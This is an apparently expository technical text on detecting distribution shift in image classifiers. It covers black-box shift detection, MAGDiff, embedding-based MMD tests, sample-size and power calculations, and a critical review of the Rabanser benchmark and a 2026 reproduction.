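*Black box shift detection* (BBSD) tests the outputs of the classifier already in use. Lipton and colleagues designed it for label shift and proved that it works in that setting. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class. The argument has three steps.

1. Under label shift, the images within each class look as before. The classifier hasn't changed either, so it makes the same mistakes at the same rates, and $q(\hat y \mid y) = p(\hat y \mid y)$.
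2. The share of each predicted class is therefore a weighted average of fixed rates:

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\, q(y).$$

3. The rates $p(\hat y \mid y)$ form the classifier's confusion matrix. If this matrix is invertible, two different sets of class frequencies can't give the same predicted shares. The predictions then change if and only if the class frequencies do.

The proof also requires that every class in deployment occurred in the original data. The classifier needn't be accurate. If it labels 35% of trucks and 30% of cars as trucks, the matrix is still invertible, but a rise in trucks from 20% to 40% of traffic increases the predicted share of trucks only from 31% to 32%. If both rates were 30%, the matrix would not be invertible, and the predicted share would be 30% for any mix of trucks and cars.

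The first step fails under covariate shift. Fog changes how trucks look, so it changes the error rates, and the new errors can cancel each other out. The table gives a constructed example for a road with only cars and trucks.

| Conditions | Trucks labelled "truck" | Cars labelled "truck" | Predicted share of trucks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 20% trucks | 80% | 10% | 24% | 88% |
| Clear, 40% trucks | 80% | 10% | 38% | 86% |
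| Fog, 20% trucks | 60% | 15% | 24% | 80% |

A test on predicted classes would detect the extra trucks but miss the fog, even though the fog reduces accuracy more. Class probabilities would also show a drop in confidence, so the usual form of BBSD runs a KS test on each softmax output with a Bonferroni correction. This should detect corruptions that make the classifier less confident or bias it towards one class, and miss those it handles well. No theorem guarantees this for covariate shift, but softmax outputs were the best representation overall in the 2019 comparison by Rabanser and colleagues.

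The outputs can be reduced further to one number, such as the *prediction entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_c f_c(x) \log f_c(x),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the probability for class $c$. Entropy is low when one class gets nearly all the probability. A single KS test on it needs no Bonferroni correction, which is a real advantage with 1,000 classes. But the outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, so a swap between equally confident classes leaves no trace. Thick fog might also lead the classifier to predict "empty road" with its usual confidence.

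### Internal features and MAGDiff

The layers before the output retain more about the image. Arnal and colleagues use them in a representation called MAGDiff, which they calculate from one fully connected layer of the deployed classifier. Let $a_i$ be the inputs to that layer for a given image, and $W_{ji}$ the weight of the connection from input $i$ to output $j$. Each connection carries the value $W_{ji}a_i$. The method averages these values over up to 1,000 training images of each class, then measures how far a new image's values are from each class average. With $m_i^{(c)}$ as the average input for class $c$, the squared distance simplifies to

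$$\sum_{i,j}\left(W_{ji}a_i - W_{ji}m_i^{(c)}\right)^2 = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j W_{ji}^2\Big)\left(a_i - m_i^{(c)}\right)^2.$$

MAGDiff thus measures a weighted distance from the image's features to the centre of each class, with more weight on features with strong connections to the next layer. With ten classes, there are ten distances, and MAGDiff applies a KS test to each, as in BBSD. The method needs no further training.

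The table shows the power, in percent, of the two methods on MNIST, with 100 images per sample and half of the window affected. The intensities run from I to VI on a scale defined by Arnal and colleagues.

| Corruption | Method | II | IV | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | MAGDiff | 29.3 | 93.3 | 100 |
| | Softmax outputs | 0.1 | 17.6 | 98.9 |
| Gaussian blur | MAGDiff | 4.3 | 63.1 | 92.4 |
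| | Softmax outputs | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Rotation, shift, zoom and shear | MAGDiff | 32.7 | 78.5 | 98.9 |
| | Softmax outputs | 0.1 | 11.5 | 86.3 |

Some of this gap probably comes from the test. A test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would report a shift in about 5% of runs even if the corruption had no effect, but the softmax test reported one in 0.1% of runs or fewer at intensity II. A permutation cut-off would have recovered some of the lost power. The softmax test was less conservative on CIFAR-10, but MAGDiff still had higher power there, at 81% compared with 30% for noise at intensity IV.

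The exception was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where MAGDiff on the last layer had an average power of 44.9%, against 46.2% for softmax outputs. MAGDiff reached 53.7% two layers earlier, which suggests that the last layer had discarded useful information. MAGDiff did not improve detection of label shift, as Arnal and colleagues had expected, since the outputs already summarise the network's information about the class. Testing both representations together did not help much either. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the stricter Bonferroni correction, but going from ten tests to twenty raises the critical KS gap by only about 6%. More likely, the softmax outputs added little that MAGDiff had not already detected.

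How well a test on internal features detects shift also depends on the network. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks on aerial photographs and tested the features just before the classification layer on photographs from other collections. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap as KS does, did well with windows of only 16 images, but its detection rate varied with the network and the new collection. An operator who replaces the deployed model should therefore measure the monitor's power again.

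### When features barely respond to noise

Mukherjee and Chang also compared clean digits with noisy copies, but the features that had separated fours from nines so well showed almost no difference between them. They used 200 images each of the digits 1, 3 and 8, and raised the noise until its standard deviation equalled that of the image. The estimated MMD² stayed at about −0.004 at every noise level, and no p-value fell below 0.97.

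The network had learned to ignore noise because Mukherjee and Chang added Gaussian noise to the digits during training, with a standard deviation of up to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that maximum is about three times the typical variation of an MNIST image. They regard the result as a strength because they wanted to compare creative works for intellectual property disputes, where a grainy copy shouldn't count as a new work. A camera monitor that ignored noise in this way would miss a fault.

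However, the experiment's design exaggerates the effect, because the clean and noisy samples contained the same 200 digits. Nearly all the p-values were 1.00, which is a sign of shared images. The result shows that heavy noise changed these features less than drawing a new sample of digits would. It can't show how well the test would do on new noisy digits, or how much of the insensitivity came from the network's training. Repeating the experiment with different digits in each sample, and with a second network that never saw noise, would settle both points.

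A test on a network's features can miss a shift that changes them very little. This can happen even if, as Mukherjee and Chang argue, two different images will practically never have identical features, since an embedding of 1,024 numbers has more than $10^{5000}$ possible values. The test is most likely to miss the kinds of alterations that the network's developers applied to images in training, so it is worth finding out what those were.

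### Embeddings from general-purpose models

A general-purpose vision model learns from a large, varied collection of images, often without labels, and its features (its *embedding*) aren't tied to the deployed classifier's task. Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether such features help detect shift in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They ran MMD on features from several networks and KS tests on the deployed classifier's outputs.

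Testing the outputs was better than testing features for detecting changes in disease prevalence, but worked badly when the scanner or the patients changed. With 250 mammography examinations, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, while every feature test except one that used a network with random weights detected at least 80%. On X-rays, the output test detected under 5% of changes in the proportion of women, while tests on features from networks trained without labels detected 85% on average with 250 images. A network trained only on ordinary photographs did as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better. The output and feature tests used different statistical methods, which could explain part of the gap between them. The feature tests all used MMD, so the differences between networks are more clearly due to the features.

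Roschewitz and colleagues then combined the two approaches by applying one Bonferroni correction to the single p-value from MMD and the p-values from the outputs. With 1,000 images, this detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time. The combination is the best-supported choice among these representations for an operator who doesn't know what will go wrong.

The choice of embedding still matters. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared six networks on microscope images of tissue, five of them built for pathology. They measured the Fréchet distance, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each set of features and compares the two fits. The distance between two halves of the same collection ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the network, so a fixed alarm threshold chosen for one embedding can't be reused for another. A permutation test avoids this problem by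 recalculating the cut-off for each embedding. Even after Bhat and colleagues divided by these baseline distances, a change of collection looked about twice as large in three of the networks (16 to 17 times the baseline) as in the other three (7 to 8 times).

They also corrupted 1,000 images in 25 ways. The table scales each network's results from 0, for the corruption that moved its features least, to 1, for the one that moved them most. The numbers therefore show how the corruptions compare within each network, but not how sensitive the network is overall.

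| Network | Trained with DINOv2 | Blur | JPEG compression | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | No | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| CONCH | No | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Phikon-v2 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| UNI2-h | Yes | 0.06 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Virchow2 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Yes | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

DINOv2 trains a network without labels to give similar features to altered copies of one image. Its standard alterations include blur but not JPEG compression, which probably explains the pattern. A monitor built on such a network might miss a lens slowly going out of focus but raise an alarm when someone changes the compression setting.

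Evidence on everyday photographs is more indirect. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to find images from unfamiliar classes. The detectors did far worse when the images from familiar classes were corrupted ones from ImageNet-C, so corruption does change CLIP's features. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), a score based on similarities within and between classes varied across corruption types by about 0.06 for CLIP and 0.13 for DINOv2. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) compared four embeddings in a related test of whether images fit an assumed model, and suggested combining several. None of the three papers measured the power of a two-sample test on corrupted camera images.

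### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who knows which representation a monitor tests can evade it. Different images can share the same features, so the attacker can start from a harmful image and adjust its pixels until its features match those of a normal one. With principal components this takes only linear algebra, and with a network the attacker can use the gradient methods that developers use for training. Rabanser and colleagues say they don't offer their approach as protection against worst-case attacks. Testing a second representation makes evasion harder, but the attacker can then search for images that match a normal image in both.

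## Why does the number of images needed depend on the strength of the shift?

Two samples of images from an unchanged camera differ a little by chance, and a test can only detect a shift that stands out from those differences. The differences shrink as the samples grow, so a test can detect weaker shifts with more images. Halving the strength of a shift quadruples the number of images needed.

### One score

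Suppose a test compares the mean brightness of $n$ reference images with that of $n$ window images. Brightness follows a bell curve, and the unit is its standard deviation among clean images. If fog raises every score by $d$, the difference in means is $d$ on average. Each mean has a variance of $1/n$, so the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, and the shift amounts to $d\sqrt{n/2}$ standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a shift when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which gives

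$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(d\sqrt{n/2} - 1.96\right) + \Phi\left(-d\sqrt{n/2} - 1.96\right).$$

The second term is the chance of an alarm in the wrong direction, which matters only for very weak shifts. A power of 80% requires the first bracket to equal 0.84. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

Zarathu's *2 sided equality*, an online sample-size calculator, uses the same formula. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 63 images per sample, while detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,570.

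Stricter testing standards increase the number of images needed much less than weaker shifts do. For a shift of half a standard deviation, raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the number from 63 to 85. If the score in question still moves by that much, a Bonferroni correction for ten scores at 80% power increases the number to 107, and a correction for all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image increases it to 213.

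The power formula also helps interpret a test that detects no shift. With 50 images per sample, the power is 71% for a shift of 0.5 but only 17% for a shift of 0.2, so a negative result is only weak evidence against a shift of 0.2. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calls a negative result uninformative if the power for the smallest relevant change is below 80%. That cut-off is a convention, and a negative result at 71% power is still some evidence against a shift of 0.5.

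### When only some images change

If only a fraction $\pi$ of the images in the window change, the average shift is $\pi d$ instead of $d$, and the number of images needed becomes $15.7/(\pi d)^2$. The table assumes that each affected image shifts by half a standard deviation.

| Affected fraction | Images per sample | Affected images in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63 | 63 |
| 50% | 252 | 126 |
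| 25% | 1,005 | 251 |
| 10% | 6,280 | 628 |

When the shift affects only 10% of the images in a window, the test needs a hundred times as many images as when it affects all of them. It also needs ten times as many affected images, because the clean images add chance variation without adding any shift.

Pullu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated an experiment by Rabanser and colleagues with Gaussian noise. The median p-value of KS tests on individual pixels fell below 0.05 with 50 or more images when all were noisy, with 200 or more when half were, and only at 10,000 when 10% were. Starting from 50, the formula predicts 200 and 5,000, which fits reasonably well because the experiment included no sample size between 1,000 and 10,000.

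The formula accounts only for the change in the mean. Suppose 10% of the images move by 5 standard deviations. The mean shifts by 0.5, just as it would if every image had moved by 0.5, but the window's variance rises from 1 to 3.25, so the test on means needs about 134 images per sample instead of 63. Looking for outliers works far better here. If the reference is large enough to establish what clean images look like, an operator could raise an alarm whenever any of 16 window images lies more than 3 standard deviations above the clean mean. This rule has a false alarm rate of about 2% and a power of 81%.

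The formula also assumes independent images. If a video camera records each scene in ten nearly identical frames, 630 frames provide only about as much information as 63 independent images.

### The size of the reference sample

With $m$ reference images and $n$ window images, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1/m + 1/n}$. Requiring the shift to equal 2.8 standard errors gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\, m}{m d^2 - 2.8^2}.$$

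For a shift of 0.5, the requirements are as follows.

| Reference images | Window images for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | about 31 |
| 1,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 46 |
| 63 | 63 |
| 40 | 146 |
| 32 | about 1,660 |
| 20 | impossible |

A very large reference set halves the number of window images needed, because it removes the random error of one of the two means. Using more than 1,000 reference images adds almost no benefit here. But a small reference set limits the test's power no matter how many window images arrive, because the error in the reference mean doesn't shrink. With 20 reference images, the power can't exceed 61%.

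Ba derives a condition of the same form for categories, such as predicted classes. Ba's test measures a divergence between two sets of class frequencies. If the reference set is too small to detect a given divergence, no window is large enough to compensate, and the only remedy is to collect more reference images.

MMD also benefits from unequal samples. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) used a trained kernel to compare CIFAR-10 with the much smaller CIFAR-10.1, taking 8,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from CIFAR-10.1. A test on equal numbers of images had 82% power, while a test that kept the eight-to-one ratio had 99.9%. Part of the gain may come from the second test's training objective, which they adapted to unequal samples.

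### The corresponding law for MMD

MMD² is the squared distance between two mean embeddings, and its estimate varies much more when there is a shift than when there is none. A simplified calculation shows why. Let $g$ be the true gap between the embeddings and $e$ the random error in the measured gap, which is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The squared distance is then

$$(g + e)^2 = g^2 + 2ge + e^2.$$

Without a shift, $g$ is zero and only $e^2$ remains, so the estimate varies by an amount of order $1/n$. (The unbiased estimate also subtracts the average of $e^2$.) The estimate is distributed as a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The weights depend on the kernel and the images, so no general table can give the cut-off, and testers usually find it by shuffling. The cut-off is $c/n$, where $c$ hardly depends on $n$ in large samples.

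With a shift, the term $2ge$ dominates in large samples. The estimate then follows a bell curve around the true MMD², with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, derive the power by asking how often this curve exceeds the cut-off:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right).$$

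The first term is the signal-to-noise ratio, the number of standard deviations by which the true MMD² exceeds zero. The second term is the cut-off in the same units. The following example uses the invented values MMD² = 0.02, $\sigma$ = 0.2 and $c$ = 2.

| Images per sample | Signal term | Cut-off term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 200 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 76% |
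| 400 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 93% |

Adding images raises the signal term and lowers the cut-off term, and both changes make a shift easier to detect. The signal term dominates in large samples, which is why deep-kernel training maximises MMD²/$\sigma$. The approximation is least accurate for weak shifts because it leaves out the variation from $e^2$.

The fraction of affected images changes the number needed in the same way. The mean embedding of a mixed window is a weighted average of the clean and corrupted mean embeddings, so if 10% of images are affected, the gap $g$ is exactly a tenth as large as when every image is corrupted. MMD² falls to a hundredth and $\sigma$ to about a tenth. In the example, 50% power takes 10,000 images instead of 100.

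These figures apply to the full test, which uses every pair of images. Sutherland and colleagues warn that the linear-time version, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of images, often needs about the square of the full test's sample size to match it. It would then need about 10,000 images to match the full test with 100.

### Dimension

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, challenged a common belief that MMD and related tests work well regardless of how many variables the data have. They attributed this belief partly to simulations in which adding variables also made the problem easier.

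Suppose every variable follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reference has a mean of zero. An experimenter who adds variables must choose whether they shift too. If the window's mean is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, only the first variable shifts, whereas if it is $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, each added variable provides more evidence of the shift. Gretton and colleagues used the second option in one experiment, and the test's power fell only slowly as variables were added.

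Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence fixed, because it governs how hard it is for any test to tell two distributions apart. In this example, the divergence equals half the squared distance between the means. It stays at 0.5 under the first option but reaches 50 with 100 variables under the second. When Reddi and colleagues held it fixed, the power of MMD fell as they added variables, at every kernel width they tried.

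This rule is reasonable for comparing tests, but real faults may not follow it. A dead pixel resembles the first option, while fog is more like the second because it changes nearly every pixel. However, neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that a higher-resolution image adds much less evidence than its pixel count suggests.

The belief also came from a theorem that the error in estimating MMD² doesn't grow with dimension. The theorem is correct, but MMD² shrinks as the dimension grows. With a mean shift of 1 and a kernel width equal to the square root of the number of variables, Reddi and colleagues' approximation gives an MMD² of about 0.033 for 10 variables and 0.0036 for 100. With 100 variables and a kernel width of 1, it gives about $5 \times 10^{-25}$.

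The chance variation of MMD² shrinks too, though more slowly, so the number of images needed doesn't grow as fast as these figures suggest. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, worked out the power for shifts in the mean. When the shift is weak relative to the number of variables, their formula implies that 80% power at a 5% level takes about

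$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\sqrt{8\sum_j v_j^2}}{s^2}$$

images per sample, where $v_j$ is the variance along component $j$ and $s$ is the length of the mean shift. With $K$ independent variables of variance 1, the sum is $K$, so the requirement grows with the square root of $K$. The table gives the requirement for $s = 0.5$, calculated without the weak-shift approximation.

| Variables | Images per sample |
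|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 32 | about 200 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | about 1,600 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) | about 11,000 |

Ramdas and colleagues prove that no test can do better in this setting if the shift may point in any direction. The extra images are needed because the direction is unknown. An operator who knew the direction could project every image onto it and would need 63 images regardless of $K$.

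They also found that the kernel width doesn't affect the test's power once the width is well above the median distance. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) reports a similar result for different kernels when there are far fewer images than variables. Both results concern shifts in the mean. Width did matter in the exposure example, where only the spread changed.

### Pixels against features

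How much a shorter representation helps depends more on what it removes than on its length. At a strength of only 0.01, the sensor fault that adds stripes to alternate columns produces a shift with a squared length of about 0.31 over 3,072 colour values. The 32 leading principal components of CIFAR-10 have an average variance of 4.8, and the other 3,040 have an average of 0.0126. If every component had the average variance of its group, the formula would give the following numbers of images.

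| Representation | Images per sample |
|---|---|
| All pixels | about 620 |
| The 3,040 minor components | about 16 |
| The 32 leading components | no number is enough |

Dropping the leading 32 components barely shortens the representation, but it removes most of the variation between scenes, which was hiding the stripes. Keeping only those 32 removes the stripes.

The number of pixels may also overstate the difficulty, because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) shows that if images lie on a smooth surface within that space, the test's power depends on the dimension of the surface. If a fixed camera's pictures differ only in light level and the position of one vehicle, they would lie on a surface of perhaps three dimensions, whatever the camera's resolution. But Wei and colleagues expect a Gaussian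 kernel on raw pixels to need huge samples to detect changes in the content of natural photographs.

### Statistical significance and the size of a shift

The same formulas imply that, with enough images, any difference the test is sensitive to will become statistically significant. With about 157,000 independent images per sample, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an invisible brightness change of 0.01 standard deviations. With ten million per sample, the p-value for that change would typically be around $10^{-110}$.

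A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it can't be used to measure the size of the difference. According to *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

An *effect size* measures how large a difference is, for example in standard deviations. The three results below all have a p-value of 0.025. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments.

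| Images per sample | Observed difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.006 to 0.094 |
| 400,000 | 0.005 | 0.0006 to 0.0094 |

Ba recommends reporting the p-value together with an estimate of the size, its confidence interval and the contribution of each category.

Relying on size alone causes the opposite mistake. Many companies monitor categories with the *population stability index*, which adds up $(p_j - q_j)\log(p_j/q_j)$ over the categories, and treat values of 0.10 and above as a moderate change. Ba notes that the false alarm rate of such a fixed threshold depends on the sample sizes and the number of categories. With ten classes and 100 images per sample, the index exceeds 0.10 about 83% of the time when nothing has changed, according to the large-sample formula Ba quotes. With 10,000 images per sample, it almost never exceeds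 0.10 by chance, and a value of 0.0034 is already significant.

An operator can avoid both mistakes by choosing the smallest difference worth acting on and comparing the whole confidence interval with it. If that difference is 0.05, the result from 40 images justifies action because its whole interval lies above 0.05. The result from 4,000 images is inconclusive, and the one from 400,000 shows that the shift is real but too small to matter.

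## How many images have experiments needed to detect corruptions?

In published experiments on small images, tests usually detected a strong change to at least half of the window with about 100 images. Weak changes, and changes to a tenth of the window, often took 1,000 to 10,000 images to detect, and some were missed even then. Most of these results come from Rabanser and colleagues, and several later papers have reused their benchmark.

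### The benchmark and its ten shifts

For the benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues used 50,000 MNIST and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images to train the networks and fit the representations. They randomly divided the other 20,000 images of each dataset into a reference half and a test half, and altered only the test half. They tested windows of 10 to 10,000 altered images against the reference at the 5% significance level, and repeated everything with five random divisions.

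They applied ten shifts, each to 10%, 50% and 100% of the images. The table shows how often (in %) KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs, the best method overall, detected each shift. The last column shows the same for the best MMD method, which used features from an untrained autoencoder.

| Shift | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise (standard deviation 1) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
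| Medium noise (10) | 13 | 23 | 37 | 30 |
| Large noise (100) | 63 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Small rotation (10°), translation (5%) and zoom (10%) | 30 | 70 | 93 | 63 |
| Medium (40°, 20%, 20%) | 67 | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| Large (90°, 40%, 40%) | 70 | 97 | 100 | 87 |
| Adversarial changes | 43 | 83 | 90 | 40 |
| Removal of class 0 | 7 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Removal of class 0 and medium rotation etc. | 93 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
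| Only class 0, with medium rotation etc. | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The adversarial changes are small pixel changes calculated to make the classifier fail. Removing class 0 is a label shift because the images in the other classes don't change.

Across all ten shifts, the KS test detected 47% of cases with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. The 79% figure depends heavily on the choice of shifts, because small noise, medium noise and the removal of class 0 accounted for more than 90% of the misses at 10,000 images. Without those three shifts, the detection rate would be about 98%.

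Each entry is based on 30 runs (two datasets, three fractions and five divisions), so its standard error can be as large as 9 percentage points. The 10% for small noise represents three detections. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would give three or more alarms in 30 runs on unchanged images about 19% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence that the test detected the noise.

The best method overall is not the best for every fault. With only 10 images, MMD on the autoencoder features detected large noise in 50% of runs, against 17% for KS on the softmax outputs. An operator who mainly expects sensor noise therefore has reason to choose MMD, despite its lower average.

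### Strength and affected fraction

Rabanser and colleagues also averaged the results by strength and by affected fraction. These are the detection rates, in percent, for KS on the softmax outputs.

| | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Medium shifts | 14 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| Large shifts | 32 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| 10% affected | 11 | 25 | 54 | 66 |
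| 50% affected | 14 | 53 | 72 | 85 |
| 100% affected | 26 | 64 | 84 | 86 |

The groups based on shift strength mix different kinds of shift. The large-shift group includes the two combined shifts, which change the classes as well as the images. With 100 images, the group's average detection rate is 82%, but the average for its other two shifts, noise and rotation, is only about 67%.

The affected fraction also means different things for different shifts. Removing 10% of class 0 removes only about 1% of all images. In the last shift of the list, every image in the window belongs to class 0, and the fraction is the share of them that are rotated. In the other combined shift, half of the images are always rotated.

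These two combined shifts make detection look easier than it is when only a small fraction of images is affected. With 100 images, they account for at least 18 of the 25 detections in the 100 runs of the 10% row. The other eight shifts therefore had at most 7 detections in 80 runs, or 9%. With 1,000 images, those eight had 34 detections in 80 runs, or 43%.

The results roughly fit the rule that detecting a shift requires a hundred times as many images when the affected fraction is a tenth as large. The test detected 64% of shifts with 100 images when the fraction was 100%, and 66% with 10,000 images when it was 10%. Without the two combined shifts, these rates still roughly match, at 55 to 58% and 58%. Likewise, the test detected 61% of shifts with 50 images at a fraction of 100%, and 60% with 200 images at 50%. However, the rule fails for very small windows. The test detected 26% of shifts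 with 10 images at a fraction of 100%, but 54% with 1,000 images at 10%.

### Test or representation?

The next table compares methods over all ten shifts, in percent. Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD only up to 1,000 images because it takes a lot of computation.

| Test | Representation | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | Softmax outputs | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| KS | Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
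| KS | 32 principal components | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| KS | Untrained autoencoder | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Chi-squared | Predicted classes | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | Learned for each test | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| MMD | Softmax outputs | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| MMD | Raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| MMD | Untrained autoencoder | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |

The test alone may not explain why the domain classifier scored 21% at 100 images and KS on softmax outputs scored 47%, because the two methods also relied on networks trained on different amounts of data. The softmax outputs came from the deployed classifier, which had learned its features from at least 40,000 labelled images. The domain classifier, a ResNet-18 with millions of parameters, had to learn from half of a small window and half of the reference data. A domain classifier that starts from pretrained features might do much better.

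Comparing rows that share a representation isolates the effect of the test. With 1,000 images, KS detected 70% of shifts on softmax outputs and MMD detected 50%. On raw pixels, KS detected 54% and MMD 55%. KS probably did better on softmax outputs because they are often extremely close to 0. If the probability of "truck" rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 in most images, the order of the scores, which is all KS depends on, changes a lot, but the distances that MMD uses hardly change.

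With 10,000 images, the principal components did worse than raw pixels (63% against 72%). This fits the calculation that keeping only the leading components discards most of the evidence of noise.

On the same family of shifts, the AutoML test of Kübler and colleagues needed 10,000 images to clearly outperform KS on softmax outputs, scoring 87% to KS's 79%.

Both datasets have only ten classes, which favours tests on softmax outputs. A classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests. If the largest gap between the KS curves stayed the same, the stricter significance level would raise the number of images needed by about 77%. The gap would probably also shrink, since a change in confidence could be spread over many similar classes.

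### The noise levels on the CIFAR-10-C scale

Rabanser and colleagues give noise standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100 without stating the pixel scale. These values make sense only if pixels range from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would obscure the image, and a test would be unlikely to miss it in 90% of runs with 10,000 images. Dividing the values by 255 puts them on the same scale as the CIFAR-10-C noise settings.

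| Noise | Standard deviation, pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, small | 0.004 |
| Benchmark, medium | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 3 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 0.10 |
| Benchmark, large | 0.39 |

Medium noise is therefore about as strong as severity 1, and large noise is almost four times as strong as severity 5. Severities 2 to 5 fall between the benchmark's medium and large levels. With 1,000 images, the detection rates were 23% at the medium level and 87% at the large level, so the benchmark is of little use for estimating how many images a test needs to detect severity 3.

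The averaging also makes it unclear how detection depended on the fraction of images corrupted. With 100 images, KS on softmax outputs detected large noise in 19 of 30 runs. It may have succeeded nearly always when 50% or 100% of the images were corrupted and never at 10%, or about two times in three at every fraction. The appendix plots each fraction and dataset separately, but each point is based on only five runs. If the true power is 50%, an estimate from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

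### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with three of the methods: KS on pixels, KS on 32 random projections, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Averaged over window sizes, their detection rates differed from the published rates by 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the method. The difference was 0.7 points for MMD at 1,000 images and KS on pixels at 10,000.

For random projections, the new detection rates were about 14 points lower than the published ones at both 10 and 1,000 images. The published rate at 1,000 images was 55%. Pullu and colleagues attribute the difference at 10 images to the few values that the KS statistic can take with so few images, but they have no full explanation for the difference at 1,000. If all 300 runs behind each average were independent, a 14-point difference would be more than three standard errors. The reproduction confirms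 the general level of the results for these three methods. It did not include softmax outputs or domain classifiers, so the evidence for the original paper's most cited results still comes only from the original runs.

For Gaussian noise, KS on pixels brought the median p-value below 0.05 with the 50, 200 and 10,000 images mentioned earlier, depending on the fraction of images affected. A median just below 0.05 corresponds to a power of only about 50%. The other methods needed more images. MMD brought the median below 0.05 only with 1,000 images, all of them affected, and KS on random projections only with 10,000.

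The low numbers for KS on pixels are probably due in part to a peculiarity of MNIST. The corner pixels of its images are always exactly black. Noise of any strength makes about half of these values positive, so the largest gap between the two KS curves is 0.5, even if nobody could see the noise. With a Bonferroni correction for 784 pixels and equal sample sizes $n$, KS reports a shift once

$$n > \frac{\ln(2 \times 784/0.05)}{D^2} \approx \frac{10.35}{D^2},$$

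where $D$ is the gap. This reproduces the published pattern.

| Affected fraction | Gap $D$ | Images needed, calculated | Smallest tested window with median p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 42 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 166 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 4,142 | 10,000 |

The medians pool runs from both datasets, half of them from MNIST, so a few detections of strong noise on CIFAR-10 are enough to bring the median below 0.05. Most camera pixels have no such fixed value. If a CIFAR-10 colour value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, medium noise increases that standard deviation by about 1%, and the same calculation for 3,072 colour values gives a requirement of more than a million images. Fifty images are therefore probably not enough for a photograph-like scene.

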